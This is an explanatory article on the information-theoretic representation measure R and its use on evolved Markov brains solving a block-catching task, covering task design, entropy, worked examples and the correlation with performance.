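# The representation measure R and what evolved Markov brains know about their environment

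## What is a Markov brain, and what question was R made to answer?

The representation measure R uses information theory to measure, in bits, how much information the internal states of an agent's controller carry about the agent's environment beyond what the sensors show at the same moment. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) described the measure in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* and tested it on Markov brains, which are small networks of logic gates evolved in simulation to steer an agent. The journal *Neural Computation* published the paper in 2013.

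In the test case, an agent six cells wide sits on the bottom row of a grid. A block two cells wide falls towards it, sliding one cell sideways at every step. The agent has four upward-looking sensors, two at each end, with a two-cell gap between them that senses nothing. When both cells of the block are over the gap, all four sensors read zero, as they would if the block were on the far side of the grid. If the agent then moves in step with the block, the sensors keep reading zero until the block lands. But to do this the agent has to move in the direction the block is sliding, and the sensor readings no longer indicate which direction that is.

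Sixteen binary nodes control this agent, and four of them are its sensors. If the agent reliably moves in the right direction, the states of the other twelve must differ in some way between the two cases. R measures that difference.

### The dispute over representation

Cognitive science developed around the idea that a mind works with internal representations of the world. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that artificial intelligence would do better to drop this idea. In the classical design, perception fed into a central processor, which reasoned over an explicit symbolic description of the surroundings. Brooks instead proposed a "subsumption architecture", a stack of layers that each produced one kind of behaviour and connected directly to the world and to the other layers, with no central description. He argued that intelligence grows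 from mobility, acute vision and the ability to behave suitably in changing surroundings, and that engineers could work towards its higher kinds by adding layers. Robots built this way reached roughly the competence of insects.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that such successes depended largely on the choice of problem. A robot that steers around a chair can sense the chair. In other problems, which they called "representation-hungry", the agent must deal with something absent or merely possible, or with a property that no simple physical signal marks. Clark and Toribio argued that it is hard to see how an agent could solve these problems without some inner state that stands in for the missing thing. The philosopher John Haugeland had set a related requirement in 1991, that a representation must stand in for something the agent's perceptual system does not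 currently reflect. A representation can therefore be wrong, because the world may have changed since the agent last looked.

Marstaller and colleagues defended representation but kept much of Brooks's programme. They agreed that research should start from agents that move and perceive, but thought the subsumption approach had stalled because it handles only problems that need no past information, and because each added layer makes the whole harder to build. They wanted evolution to produce the world model, since having engineers write it by hand had been the trouble with the classical design. But evolved networks are notoriously hard to interpret because nobody designed them, so nobody can point to the part that holds the position of the block. They therefore needed a measure that an experimenter could apply without first understanding the wiring.

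The definition of R also assumes that a statistical correlation between an agent's internal states and its environment counts as representation, once what the sensors account for is removed. A philosopher need not grant this, since Haugeland's "standing in" sounds like more than correlation. But the assumption replaces the question of whether an agent represents its world with the question of how many bits it represents, which can be answered for any system whose states one can record.

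### Nodes, gates and one update

*Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes a Markov brain as a list of node values, the "state buffer", and a set of gates that read from the list and write to it. It has no layers, and its parts can each do something different, unlike the layered units of a conventional artificial neural network, which all perform the same kind of operation and differ only in their connection weights. In the block-catching agent, the list has sixteen binary entries, for four sensor nodes, ten hidden nodes and two motor nodes.

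A gate reads one to four nodes and writes to one to four. Its truth table fixes the output for every possible input. Hintze and colleagues give the example of a gate with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is 1 if both inputs are 1 (logical AND) and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the inputs differ (exclusive or, XOR) and 0 otherwise. This gate's truth table has four rows, one for each possible pair of inputs.

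In the general form, the table holds probabilities, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Such gates are called "hidden Markov gates", after the hidden Markov models of statistics, and Markov brains are named after these gates. For the block-catching task, Marstaller and colleagues allowed only probabilities of 0 and 1, which makes every gate deterministic.

One cycle of perception and action runs as follows.

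1. The world sets the four sensor nodes.
2. Every gate reads its input nodes and looks up the matching row of its table. All gates work at once, from the same old state.
3. The outputs form the new state. Where two gates write to one node, the node becomes 1 if either wrote a 1. (This is the rule in the older, two-valued implementations; later ones add the outputs up.) A node that no gate writes to is 0.
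4. The two motor nodes give the command: 01 moves the agent one cell right, 10 moves it one cell left, and 00 and 11 leave it where it is.
5. The block falls one row, and the world overwrites the sensor nodes with a new reading.

Each update overwrites the whole state, so a hidden node keeps its value only if some gate writes that value back. The simplest memory is a gate that reads one sensor and one hidden node and writes their logical OR back to the hidden node. Once the sensor has been on, the hidden node stays at 1 permanently.

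Two gates are enough to detect motion. One gate copies the second sensor into a hidden node, which then holds that sensor's previous reading. The other gate reads this hidden node along with the first and second sensors. If the agent is standing still, both sensors are on, and the hidden node is 0, then the block has just arrived over the second sensor from the left. This circuit is a hand-built example, and evolved brains are rarely so neat, but it has the essential feature of a gate that combines a present reading with a trace of a past one. Ten hidden nodes have 1,024 joint states, so they can hold a fair number of such traces, and the same sensor reading can lead to different actions depending on which state the brain is in.

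### The genome and the evolutionary algorithm

The gates are encoded in a genome, a string of whole numbers from 0 to 255, rather than chosen by a person. A program scans the genome for a start codon, a pair of neighbouring numbers that marks the beginning of a gene, much as a start codon in DNA marks where the code for a protein begins. In the 2012 experiments the pair is 42 followed by 213, an arbitrary choice. The numbers after it specify a single gate, giving its number of inputs and outputs, the nodes it reads, the nodes it writes, and then the entries of its table. A gate with three inputs and two outputs needs two numbers for the counts, five for the connections and 2⁵ = 32 for the table, 39 in all.

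Most of the genome encodes nothing, so many mutations have no effect. Genes can overlap, and each reserves 256 places for its table, enough for the largest gate, so a mutation that changes the number of inputs leaves the stored entries intact. A start codon appears by chance only once in 65,536 pairs, so Marstaller and colleagues inserted four at arbitrary places in each random starting genome of 5,000 numbers. Otherwise most populations would have begun with no gates. It is also possible to mutate the network directly, without a genome, but Hintze and colleagues regard such direct encodings as fragile.

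The evolutionary procedure is a genetic algorithm, a search method that copies the better candidates in a population with random changes and repeats. The population here is 100 genomes. Each generation, every genome yields a brain, and every brain faces all 80 starting conditions of the task. Performance w is the share of the 80 decisions that are correct. Selection uses a steeper score, the fitness:

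$$\text{fitness} = 1.1^{\,80(2w-1)}$$

Each correct decision multiplies an agent's fitness by 1.1, and each wrong one divides it by 1.1. An agent that is right half the time has a fitness of 1, and a perfect agent has a fitness of about 2,048. Correcting one wrong decision raises fitness by 21 per cent at any level of performance, so small improvements still matter when an agent is already good. Genomes enter the next generation with a probability proportional to their fitness, and even the best one is not guaranteed a place.

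When a genome is copied, each number in it has a 0.5 per cent chance of being replaced at random, which means about 25 changes per copy in a genome of 5,000 numbers. Each copy also has a 2 per cent chance of losing a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers, and a 5 per cent chance of having a stretch of that size duplicated and inserted elsewhere. Duplication can produce a spare copy of a working gate, which later mutations can alter. Because duplication is more common than deletion, genomes tend to grow, but they cannot shrink below 1,024 numbers or exceed 20,000.

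Marstaller and colleagues ran the algorithm for 10,000 generations and repeated the experiment 200 times from new random genomes. Each run is called a replicate. At the end of each replicate, they took the most successful agent and traced its ancestry back to the random genome at the start. The algorithm never mixes two parents, so every agent has exactly one ancestor in each earlier generation, and its ancestry forms a single chain called the line of descent. The ancestry of any other member of the final population soon merges with this chain. The line of descent contains every mutation that led to the final agent and leaves out the thousands of side branches that died out. When they plot a quantity against evolutionary time, they measure it in the agents along this line.

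### The block-catching task

The task had already featured in the same dispute. It is called active categorical perception because the agent has to sort objects into categories while moving, and its movement changes what it perceives. Randall Beer, who studies simple agents as dynamical systems, introduced the original version in 1996 and analysed it at length in 2003. Circles and diamonds fell straight down, and an evolved neural network moved the agent sideways to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Beer explained the behaviour through the joint dynamics of network, body and environment, without referring to representations, and wrote that the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". On this view, the distinction arises only as the network, in its particular body, interacts with its surroundings.

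In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Clark questioned this account by imagining a child playing the same task as a video game. The child may make a move and know at once that it was a mistake. Her action then doesn't match what she knows, and an account that treats neural, bodily and environmental factors all alike has no obvious place for that mismatch. Clark suspected that researchers would find inner states that code for the relevant features in any system that really knows circles from diamonds. R can be read as a way to look for such states.

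In Beer's version, though, the agent had little need for this kind of memory. As Marstaller and colleagues point out, once the network has settled into the pattern of activity for one category, that pattern can drive the response directly. A research group in Maastricht built a version that requires more of this memory. It replaced the circles and diamonds with small and large blocks, and many sensor readings could come from either size. The thesis behind it, van Dartel's *Situated representation* (2005), explains that this ambiguity was meant to force a successful agent to represent whatever it needed.

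In *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005) found that reactive agents, whose action depends only on the current sensor reading, could also cope. This was a problem for anyone hoping to prove that an inner model is necessary. The agents used the environment as an external memory. An agent that jumps one way after one reading and another way after a different reading ends up in a different place relative to the block, so its next reading depends on its past even though it has no internal memory.

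How well this trick works depends on the sensors. De Croon, van Dartel and Postma, in *Evolutionary Learning Outperforms Reinforcement Learning on Non-Markovian Tasks*, tested this on a revised version of the task, with a grid 20 cells wide and 10 high and agents that could jump up to ten cells in one step. Guessing gives 50 per cent correct. Memoryless agents with four working sensors evolved to 85.2 per cent on average, and the best reached 88.75 per cent. With only two working sensors, the second and the fourth, the average was 76.6 per cent. De Croon and colleagues checked all 194,481 possible memoryless policies for that layout, and none did better than 77.5 per cent. So a good score on this kind of task is not evidence of memory, at least when a memoryless agent with the same sensors could reach it.

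Marstaller and colleagues changed the set-up again. Their world is 20 cells wide and 20 high, and its left and right edges join, so whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. The extra height gives the agent more time to work out the block's direction. The agent must catch blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide. Blocks fall for 20 steps while sliding steadily left or right, and the agent catches a block if they overlap by at least one cell at the end. Twenty starting columns, two sizes and two directions make the 80 starting conditions. The agent's own starting position makes no difference because the world wraps around.

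The agent can move only one cell per step. This probably closes off much of the external-memory trick, since an agent that cannot jump has few ways to store its past in its position. Marstaller and colleagues state flatly that their version cannot be solved without memory, but they do not show the data. The layout of the sensors at least makes the claim plausible. Only eight readings can occur, and one can count, for each, how many of the 20 possible horizontal positions of a block relative to the agent produce it:

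| Sensor reading | Positions of a small block | Positions of a large block |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 14 | 11 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 3 |
| 0100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0 | 1 |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 |
| 0011 | 1 | 3 |
| 0001 | 1 | 1 |

Three sensor readings determine the block's size. If only the second sensor or only the third is on, the block is small, because a large one would also cover the sensor beside it or the one across the gap. If the second and third are both on and the outer two are off, the block is large and spans the gap exactly. Each of these readings occurs in only one of the 40 combinations of size and position. In the other 37, the reading fits either size, including the case from the beginning of this section, where a small block lies entirely over the gap.

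The block's direction is harder to determine than its size. Any one of three readings is enough to determine the size, but no single reading is enough to determine the direction, because a block in a given position produces the same reading whichever way it is sliding. The agent needs to know the direction to escape a large block directly overhead, because if it moves the same way as the block, it stays underneath.

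Two successive readings can show which way a block is moving, which a single reading cannot. If the agent stands still while a small block crosses from left to right, the sensors read 1000, 1100, 0100, 0000, 0010, 0011 and 0001 in turn. A block crossing from right to left gives the same series in reverse. A large block produces 1100 for three steps instead of one, so a repeated 1100 also suggests that the block is large. This inference holds only if the agent is at rest, because 1100 also repeats when the agent moves along with a small block. To interpret a change in its sensors, the brain must therefore take account of the agent's last move, which, like the previous reading, has to come from somewhere other than the current reading.

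### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much of this a brain has retained takes two ideas from Claude Shannon's theory of information. The first is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable that can take several values. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can mostly guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

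Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen, and a lamp on the near side lights up for heads. The lamp is faulty and shows the wrong result one time in ten, whichever way the coin falls. Before looking at the lamp, an observer is uncertain by 1 bit. Afterwards the observer faces odds of nine to one, so 0.47 bits remain. The lamp has removed the other 0.53. That is the mutual information between coin and lamp, the second idea:

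$$I(X:Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin removes as much uncertainty about the lamp as the lamp does about the coin. A lamp that flickers at random has zero mutual information with the coin. A lamp that is always wrong has a full bit, just like one that is always right, because an observer who knows about the fault can reverse the signal. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related, regardless of how one encodes the other or whether anyone uses the relationship.

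In the block-catching task, the block's size and direction each have 1 bit of uncertainty, because the 80 starting conditions are split evenly between large and small blocks and between the two directions. The table of sensor readings shows that, if all 20 relative positions are equally likely, a single reading removes on average only about 0.12 bits of the uncertainty about size and none of the uncertainty about direction. The reduction for size is small because 29 of the 40 combinations of size and position produce one of three readings (0000, 1000 and 0001) that leave the odds of a large block at or near even.

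A working agent's behavior makes some positions more likely than others. It follows small blocks and moves away from large ones, so its sensor readings come to depend on the block's size. An internal node that only copied a sensor would then also carry information about size, without representing anything absent from the sensor reading. R therefore counts only the mutual information between environment and internal states that remains once the sensor reading is given, I(E:M|S), where E is the environment, M the internal states and S the sensors.

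## How is R defined and calculated?

The bar in I(E:M|S) means that one compares the environment with the internal states separately for each sensor reading. Imagine a long record of an agent at work, with one entry per time step giving the values of E, S and M. An experimenter sorts the entries into piles, one for each sensor reading. All the entries in a pile have the same S, so the sensors cannot explain any relationship between E and M inside it. The experimenter calculates the mutual information between E and M within each pile and takes the average, weighting each pile by its share p(s) of the record:

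$$R = I(E:M|S) = \sum_s p(s)\, I(E:M|S=s)$$

The same quantity is a difference between two conditional entropies:

$$R = H(E|S) - H(E|S,M)$$

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the environment after seeing only the agent's sensors. The second is the uncertainty that remains if the observer also sees the agent's internal states. R is the number of bits of information about the environment that the observer gains from seeing those internal states.

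R is never negative, because on average extra knowledge cannot make an observer more uncertain. It cannot exceed H(E|S), because the internal states can only remove uncertainty that remains once the sensor readings are known. Mutual information is symmetric, so R cannot exceed H(M|S) either. If the sensor readings fully determine an agent's internal states, its R is therefore zero.

An earlier version of the measure dates from a 2009 conference in Sydney. *Measuring representation* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2010) proposed R for neural networks and related it to principal components analysis, a standard method for finding the few directions along which the activity of many nodes varies most. Unlike that method, which needs only the activity of the nodes, R also needs a record of the environment.

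### The camera argument

Marstaller and colleagues use a digital camera to explain why they condition on the sensors. The camera's chip turns each scene into a distinct pattern of states, so the mutual information between scene and camera is very high. But the camera only stores its input, without extracting anything from the picture or learning anything that will affect its later states. Its R is zero because its sensor states S fully determine its internal states M. This makes H(M|S) zero, and R cannot be larger than H(M|S).

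This works only while the lens still points at the scene. If someone turns the camera toward a wall, the stored picture carries information about the scene that the lens no longer provides, and R becomes positive. R conditions only on the current sensor reading, so it counts any trace of earlier readings, whether or not the agent has processed it. The doctoral dissertation *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) acknowledges that the internal states can depend on earlier inputs, and often do.

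A stored picture of an absent scene meets Haugeland's "standing in" requirement, but not a further condition that Marstaller and colleagues attach to the camera example, that the content of a representation depends on the system's goals. The formula for R does not include goals. Marstaller and colleagues instead look for that connection in their experiments, by testing whether R and performance rise together.

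### Three ways to write R

For calculation, it is easiest to replace the conditional entropies with joint ones. The joint entropy H(E,S) is the uncertainty about the pair of values E and S taken together. Knowing S removes H(S) of it, so H(E|S) = H(E,S) − H(S). In the same way, H(E|S,M) = H(E,M,S) − H(M,S). Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$R = H(E,S) + H(M,S) - H(S) - H(E,M,S)$$

Marstaller and colleagues used a longer form. They started from the total correlation, which is the amount by which the three separate entropies add up to more than the joint entropy:

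$$H_{\text{corr}} = H(E) + H(M) + H(S) - H(E,M,S)$$

It is zero if the three variables are independent, and it grows with any dependence among them. From this they subtracted what the sensors share with the environment and what they share with the internal states:

$$R = H_{\text{corr}} - I(S:E) - I(S:M)$$

The two forms are equal. Since I(S:E) = H(S) + H(E) − H(E,S) and I(S:M) = H(S) + H(M) − H(M,S), the subtraction cancels H(E), H(M) and one H(S), adds H(E,S) and H(M,S), and leaves −H(S). Kirkpatrick sets out this proof and prefers the short form because it takes fewer operations, which saves computing time and reduces rounding error. The original papers also use the notation H(E:M|S), with a colon, for I(E:M|S).

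The papers give a third form as well:

$$R = I(E:M) - I(E:M:S)$$

The papers describe the three-way term I(E:M:S) as the information that all three variables share. They illustrate it with a Venn diagram of three overlapping circles, in which R is the part of the overlap between E and M that lies outside S. R can be larger than I(E:M), as two small examples show, although the diagram suggests that R is only what remains of I(E:M) after the sensors' share is removed.

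### A bit that the sensor no longer shows

Suppose the environment consists of a single fair bit D, which stays the same for two steps. At step 1 the agent's one sensor shows D, and its one memory node holds 0. At step 2 the sensor reads 0 whatever D is, and the memory node holds D. A single gate that copies the sensor into the memory node would produce this behaviour. The four possible situations are equally likely:

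| Step | E | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At step 1 the sensor leaves no uncertainty about D, so R is 0 bits. At step 2 the sensor gives no information about D but the memory node removes all uncertainty about it, so R is 1 bit.

Now pool the two steps, as one does when counting over a whole trial. Three different combinations of E, S and M occur, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and their entropy is 1.5 bits. The pairs (E,S) and (M,S) have the same three probabilities and therefore also 1.5 bits each. The sensor reads 0 in three cases out of four, which gives H(S) = 0.81. So

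$$R = 1.5 + 1.5 - 0.81 - 1.5 \approx 0.69 \text{ bits}$$

Sorting the cases into piles by sensor reading gives the same answer. When the sensor reads 1, D must be 1, so that pile adds nothing to R. When the sensor reads 0, D is 0 in two cases out of three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, and the memory node removes all of it. This pile holds three quarters of the cases, so R is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits.

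The pooled value is higher than 0.5, the average of the two steps, because the calculation leaves out the time step. An observer who knew it was step 1 could read D off the sensor, but without knowing the step, they cannot tell whether a reading of 0 shows D or shows nothing. The memory node also resolves this uncertainty, so part of the pooled R comes from leaving out the time step.

The plain mutual information I(E:M) in the pooled record is only about 0.31 bits, less than half of R. Without the sensor reading, a memory node at 0 may have stored a 0 or may not have stored anything yet. The sensor reading removes this ambiguity, because a 0 in memory together with a 1 on the sensor can only mean that D is 1. R therefore exceeds I(E:M), since conditioning on the sensors makes the memory node more informative. The three-way term accounts for the difference, so it is about −0.38.

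### Information that exists only in combination

The effect is largest when E and S are independent fair bits and M is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ. In the pile where the sensor reads 0, M always equals E, and in the pile where it reads 1, M is always the opposite of E. Each pile therefore contains a full bit of mutual information, so R = 1. When the piles are mixed, these opposite relationships cancel. M is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever E is, so I(E:M) = 0.

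With a single-bit version of the camera added, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | I(E:M) | R | I(E:M:S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: S and M both copy E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remembered bit, step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remembered bit, step 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remembered bit, steps pooled | 0.31 | 0.69 | −0.38 |
| M = E XOR S | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The three-way term is positive when sensors and internal states duplicate each other, and negative when each makes the other more informative. These effects can occur together and partly cancel. Partial information decomposition separates them by dividing what two sources reveal about a third variable into what each alone provides, what both provide, and what only the combination provides. R is what the internal states alone provide plus what only the combination provides. The three-way term is what both provide minus what only the combination provides. *Partial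 Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations* (2022) applies this method to artificial neural networks.

Part of the block-catching task is very close to the XOR case, because a stored sensor reading and the current one give the block's direction only in combination. The three-way term should therefore be negative, and *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) describes it as "for the most part negative". The paper contrasts this with an older proposal by William Phillips and Wolf Singer, who called the term "coherent information" and assumed that evolution had maximised it. According to Hintze and colleagues, evolution maximises R instead.

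R measures what the internal states add for an observer who already has the sensor reading. This description is more accurate than a popular one in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2015), which explains R as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed". The "eyes closed" description fits the remembered bit at step 2, where the memory node alone is enough, but it doesn't fit the XOR case, where R is at its maximum even though an observer can learn nothing about the environment from the internal state alone.

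### From recordings to probabilities

For an evolved agent, the probabilities in these formulas are estimated from recordings of its behavior. Marstaller and colleagues put the agent back into the simulated world and recorded the states of all sixteen nodes and of the environment at every time step. The 80 trials of 20 steps each yield 1,600 entries. The probability of a state is the share of entries in which it occurs, and the probability of a combination is the share in which all its parts occur together. In an example from Kirkpatrick, a sensor state that appears twice in a lifetime of ten steps has a probability of 0.2. A state that never appears gets a probability of zero, even if the brain could enter it. R can be calculated from the probabilities of the states of S, (E,S), (M,S) and (E,M,S).

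Kirkpatrick calls the counts an approximation, because an agent visits only some of the possible states in its lifetime. But the counts have no sampling error when a deterministic brain runs the full set of trials and starts each one from the same internal state, because a second run would give an identical record. They become estimates if the gates are probabilistic, the sensors are noisy or the agent faces only some of the trials. Short records then tend to make R too high, because many of the 4,096 joint states of twelve binary nodes may turn up only once, and a state that turns up once appears to predict its environment perfectly.

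Because the frequencies depend on where the agent goes, R describes a brain in a particular body, doing a particular task. The same network of gates would have a different R in a different world. R cannot be calculated from the brain alone, and some tasks have no state of the world for the brain to represent. For this reason, Schossau and colleagues did not measure R in the Markov brains they evolved to produce sequences of zeros and ones that were as random as possible. The only input to those brains was a bit that flipped at every step.

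### Reducing the world to four features

In the block-catching task, the experimenter has to decide how to describe the world. The 80 starting conditions and 20 time steps make 1,600 different world states. Marstaller and colleagues did not expect an agent to tell all of these apart, so they reduced them to four binary features.

A second reason not to list every world state in E is mathematical. Each of the 1,600 world states occurs exactly once in a full set of trials, so if E listed them all, it would determine both S and M, and R would reduce to H(M|S), the uncertainty about the internal states given the sensors. Any variation inside the brain would then count as representation. A hidden node that switched on and off at alternate steps would count, because it would indicate whether the block was in an odd or an even row.

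The features are:

| Feature | Value 0 | Value 1 | Uncertainty left by the sensors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor hit | no sensor on | at least one sensor on | 0 |
| Left or right | block to the left of the agent | block to the right of the agent | 0.62 |
| Size | two cells wide | four cells wide | 0.88 |
| Direction | moving left | moving right | 1 |

Two block positions are neither left nor right of the agent, so Marstaller and colleagues count a block centred over the agent as left and one exactly ten cells away as right.

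The last column gives H(E|S) for each feature alone, assuming all 20 relative positions are equally likely. This value depends on the sensor layout and is an upper limit on R for that feature. Apart from sensor hit, left or right has the lowest limit, because any active sensor indicates which side the block is on, so the side is uncertain only when the reading is 0000. For all four features together, the limit is about 2.5 bits. A real agent seeks out some positions and avoids others, which changes these values. Kirkpatrick takes 3 bits as the theoretical maximum, one for each feature other than sensor hit.

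Restricting E to one feature gives the R for that feature. One can also restrict M to a single node, or pair the present internal states with an earlier state of the environment. The R values for single features need not add up to the R for all of them together. Suppose a node were 1 for large blocks moving left and small blocks moving right, and 0 otherwise. If all positions were equally likely, its R would be 1 bit for size and direction together, but zero for size alone and about 0.12 bits for direction alone.

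Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects their own view of what matters in this world and leaves out information that an agent could discover, though they found it sufficient in hindsight. The list depends on the task. In a number task that Kirkpatrick also uses, an agent sees two numbers in sequence, each as a pattern of active sensors, and must indicate which is larger. The features for that task are the two numbers and whether the first or the second is larger.

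### The sensor-hit feature

The sensor reading S fully determines sensor hit, which is whether at least one sensor is on. The internal states M therefore have no uncertainty about this feature left to remove, so its R must be zero in every node of every brain, however the agent behaves. For the same reason, adding sensor hit to the other three features cannot change the total. This requires only that E, S and M all come from the same instant.

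Marstaller and colleagues nevertheless plot R for sensor hit alongside the other three features, on the same scale, for six nodes of one evolved brain. Later work drops sensor hit. Hintze and colleagues keep size, location and direction, saying that earlier experiments had shown an agent needs to know these three things to solve the task. Kirkpatrick's reason is that agents typically do not evolve representations of sensor hit.

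Kirkpatrick, however, describes that feature as whether the block is above the agent or next to it, which is slightly different from whether a sensor is on. A small block exactly over the gap is above the agent but activates no sensor. The two descriptions disagree in only this one of the 40 combinations of size and position, but as a result the sensors no longer completely determine the feature. R could therefore be above zero on Kirkpatrick's description, and could reach about 0.15 bits in the original 20-cell world if all positions are equally likely.

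### Which nodes belong to M

In the 2013 paper, M consists of the ten hidden nodes and the two motor nodes. Hintze and colleagues count only the ten hidden nodes. Kirkpatrick also leaves out the motor nodes and typically uses eight hidden nodes per brain.

M can reasonably include the motor nodes, since gates can read them and they can supply the memory of the agent's last move that the task requires. But adding nodes to M can raise R and can never lower it, so R is at least as high with the motor nodes included as it is for the hidden nodes alone. Even a reactive agent may then score above zero. If one records the nodes just after the sensors take a new reading, the motor nodes still hold the response to the previous reading, which carries information about the past even if no gate ever uses it. Values of R from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the tasks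 are nearly the same.

### Nodes with continuous values

Marstaller and colleagues also evolved artificial neural networks for the block-catching task, with the same numbers of sensor, hidden and motor nodes. The hidden nodes of these networks can take any value between −1 and 1, so one cannot simply count their states. Before calculating R, they converted negative values to 0 and positive values to 1, which they argued does not bias R.

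Their argument starts from what happens when one divides the range of a continuous variable X into bins of width Δ and calculates the entropy of the bin number. The result depends on the bins. Halving their width adds about one bit, because an observer must now also find out in which half of the old bin the value lies. For narrow bins,

$$H(X^{\Delta}) \approx h(X) - \log_2 \Delta$$

where X^Δ is the binned variable and h(X), the differential entropy, does not depend on the bins. In the total correlation, the bin term for each variable occurs once with a plus sign, in that variable's own entropy, and once with a minus sign, in the joint entropy. The terms cancel. They also cancel in I(S:E) and I(S:M), and therefore in R. The R of the binned variables should then be close to the R of the continuous ones.

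As Marstaller and colleagues note, the match is exact only as the bin width shrinks to zero. A threshold at zero makes two bins, the coarsest possible division. Suppose a node settles at 0.1 for small blocks and at 0.9 for large ones. It distinguishes the sizes perfectly, but the threshold turns both values into 1, so the node's R for size becomes zero. In general, merging values of M can lower R but cannot raise it, so the thresholded R is a lower bound on the continuous R.

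Finer bins can inflate R. A network that feeds its values back into itself can keep small traces of its history in their later decimal places. At full precision, all 1,600 recorded internal states might differ. M would then identify the exact trial and moment, and R would equal its upper limit, H(E|S), even if the differences were too small to affect the agent's movements. The R of a neural network therefore depends on how the experimenter sets the bins, a choice that does not arise for the binary nodes of a Markov brain.

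## Does R rise as brains get better at their task?

Before evolving any controllers, Marstaller and colleagues generated 100,000 random Markov brains and 100,000 random neural networks and measured the performance and R of each. They made the genomes in the same way as the starting genomes for evolution.

A brain whose sensors have no influence on its motors makes the correct decision in 45 per cent of trials, a score set by the geometry of the task. The agent makes the same moves in every trial and always finishes in the same place, while the 20 starting columns spread the block's landing place evenly over the bottom row. A small block overlaps the six-cell agent in 7 of the 20 landing positions, and a large block in 9. The agent therefore catches 35 per cent of the small blocks and avoids 55 per cent of the large ones, which gives 36 correct decisions out of 80.

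High scores were very rare among the random controllers, as Marstaller and colleagues expected. The two kinds of controller did not differ in their distributions of performance or R, so any later difference between them arose during evolution. A random brain can have an R above zero when a gate happens to copy a sensor into a hidden node, even if no motor depends on that node.

Marstaller and colleagues then ran 200 replicates of 10,000 generations for each kind of controller. The neural networks' genomes encoded "neuronal gates". Each gate multiplied the values of some nodes by evolved weights, added the results, and applied the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. The wiring could also evolve, as in a Markov brain, because a gate could connect any nodes and mutations could add or remove gates.

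| | Markov brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates that reached perfect performance | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Best final performance | 80 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Average R over the generations | rose | rose, but to a lower level |
| Rank correlation of R with performance at the end | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| P-value of the correlation | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.15 |

The correlations are Spearman coefficients, which compare the replicates' ranking by R with their ranking by performance. A coefficient of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they have no tendency to agree. The P-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if R and performance were unrelated.

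The networks were still improving when the runs ended, and more generations might have produced perfect ones. Marstaller and colleagues also warn against comparing how fast the two kinds evolved, because the same mutation rate has very different effects on a truth table and on a set of weights. Average R stayed below 0.8 bits for both kinds, well short of the maximum of about 2.5 bits that the sensors allow if all block positions are equally likely. These averages include the many replicates that never mastered the task.

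### Rising together and ranking together

On average, R and performance both rise over the generations, but this does not show that fitter brains have higher R. Suppose two lineages both start with a performance of 50 per cent and an R of 0.1 bits. One ends at 90 per cent and 0.3 bits, and the other at 80 per cent and 0.5 bits. R and performance rise in both lineages, but the fitter final brain has the lower R.

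Any quantity that grows during evolution will seem to follow performance in such a plot. Genomes in this experiment tend to get longer, so average genome length would probably rise with performance too, but that would not be evidence that longer genomes make brains better at catching blocks.

Following a single lineage more closely does not solve the problem, because each brain inherits most of its genome from the one before. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, evolved Markov brains to steer an agent through a maze and measured them every 500 generations along the line of descent. A significance test that treated these measurements as independent would count much of the same evidence repeatedly, so Edlund and colleagues took one late brain from each of 64 separate runs and correlated their measures across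 the runs.

The coefficients of 0.55 and −0.10 come from a comparison of this kind, with one final brain per replicate. For Markov brains, the result supports the claim that fitter brains have higher R, although a coefficient of 0.55 means that the ranking by R accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variance in the ranking by performance. The claim fails for neural networks. With 200 replicates, the 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.10 runs from about −0.24 to 0.04, well below the Markov brains' 0.55.

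Marstaller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that R increases with fitness during evolution "independent of the system used". This is true of the averages over generations, but not of the ranking of the final brains.

Even for Markov brains, part of the correlation may be a by-product of good behaviour, because M in the 2013 experiment includes the two motor nodes. When an agent follows blocks well, these nodes contain information about the block's direction. The brain must have computed the direction earlier, but acting on it also adds to R. Correlating performance with the R of the ten hidden nodes alone would show how much of the 0.55 correlation depends on the motor nodes.

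Marstaller and colleagues also suggest that R should predict an agent's long-term adaptive success. The correlation at the end of the runs doesn't test this, because it compares R with performance in the same brain. A test would measure R in early ancestors, preferably ones that performed equally well, and compare it with the performance of their descendants thousands of generations later.

### Why might neural networks be different?

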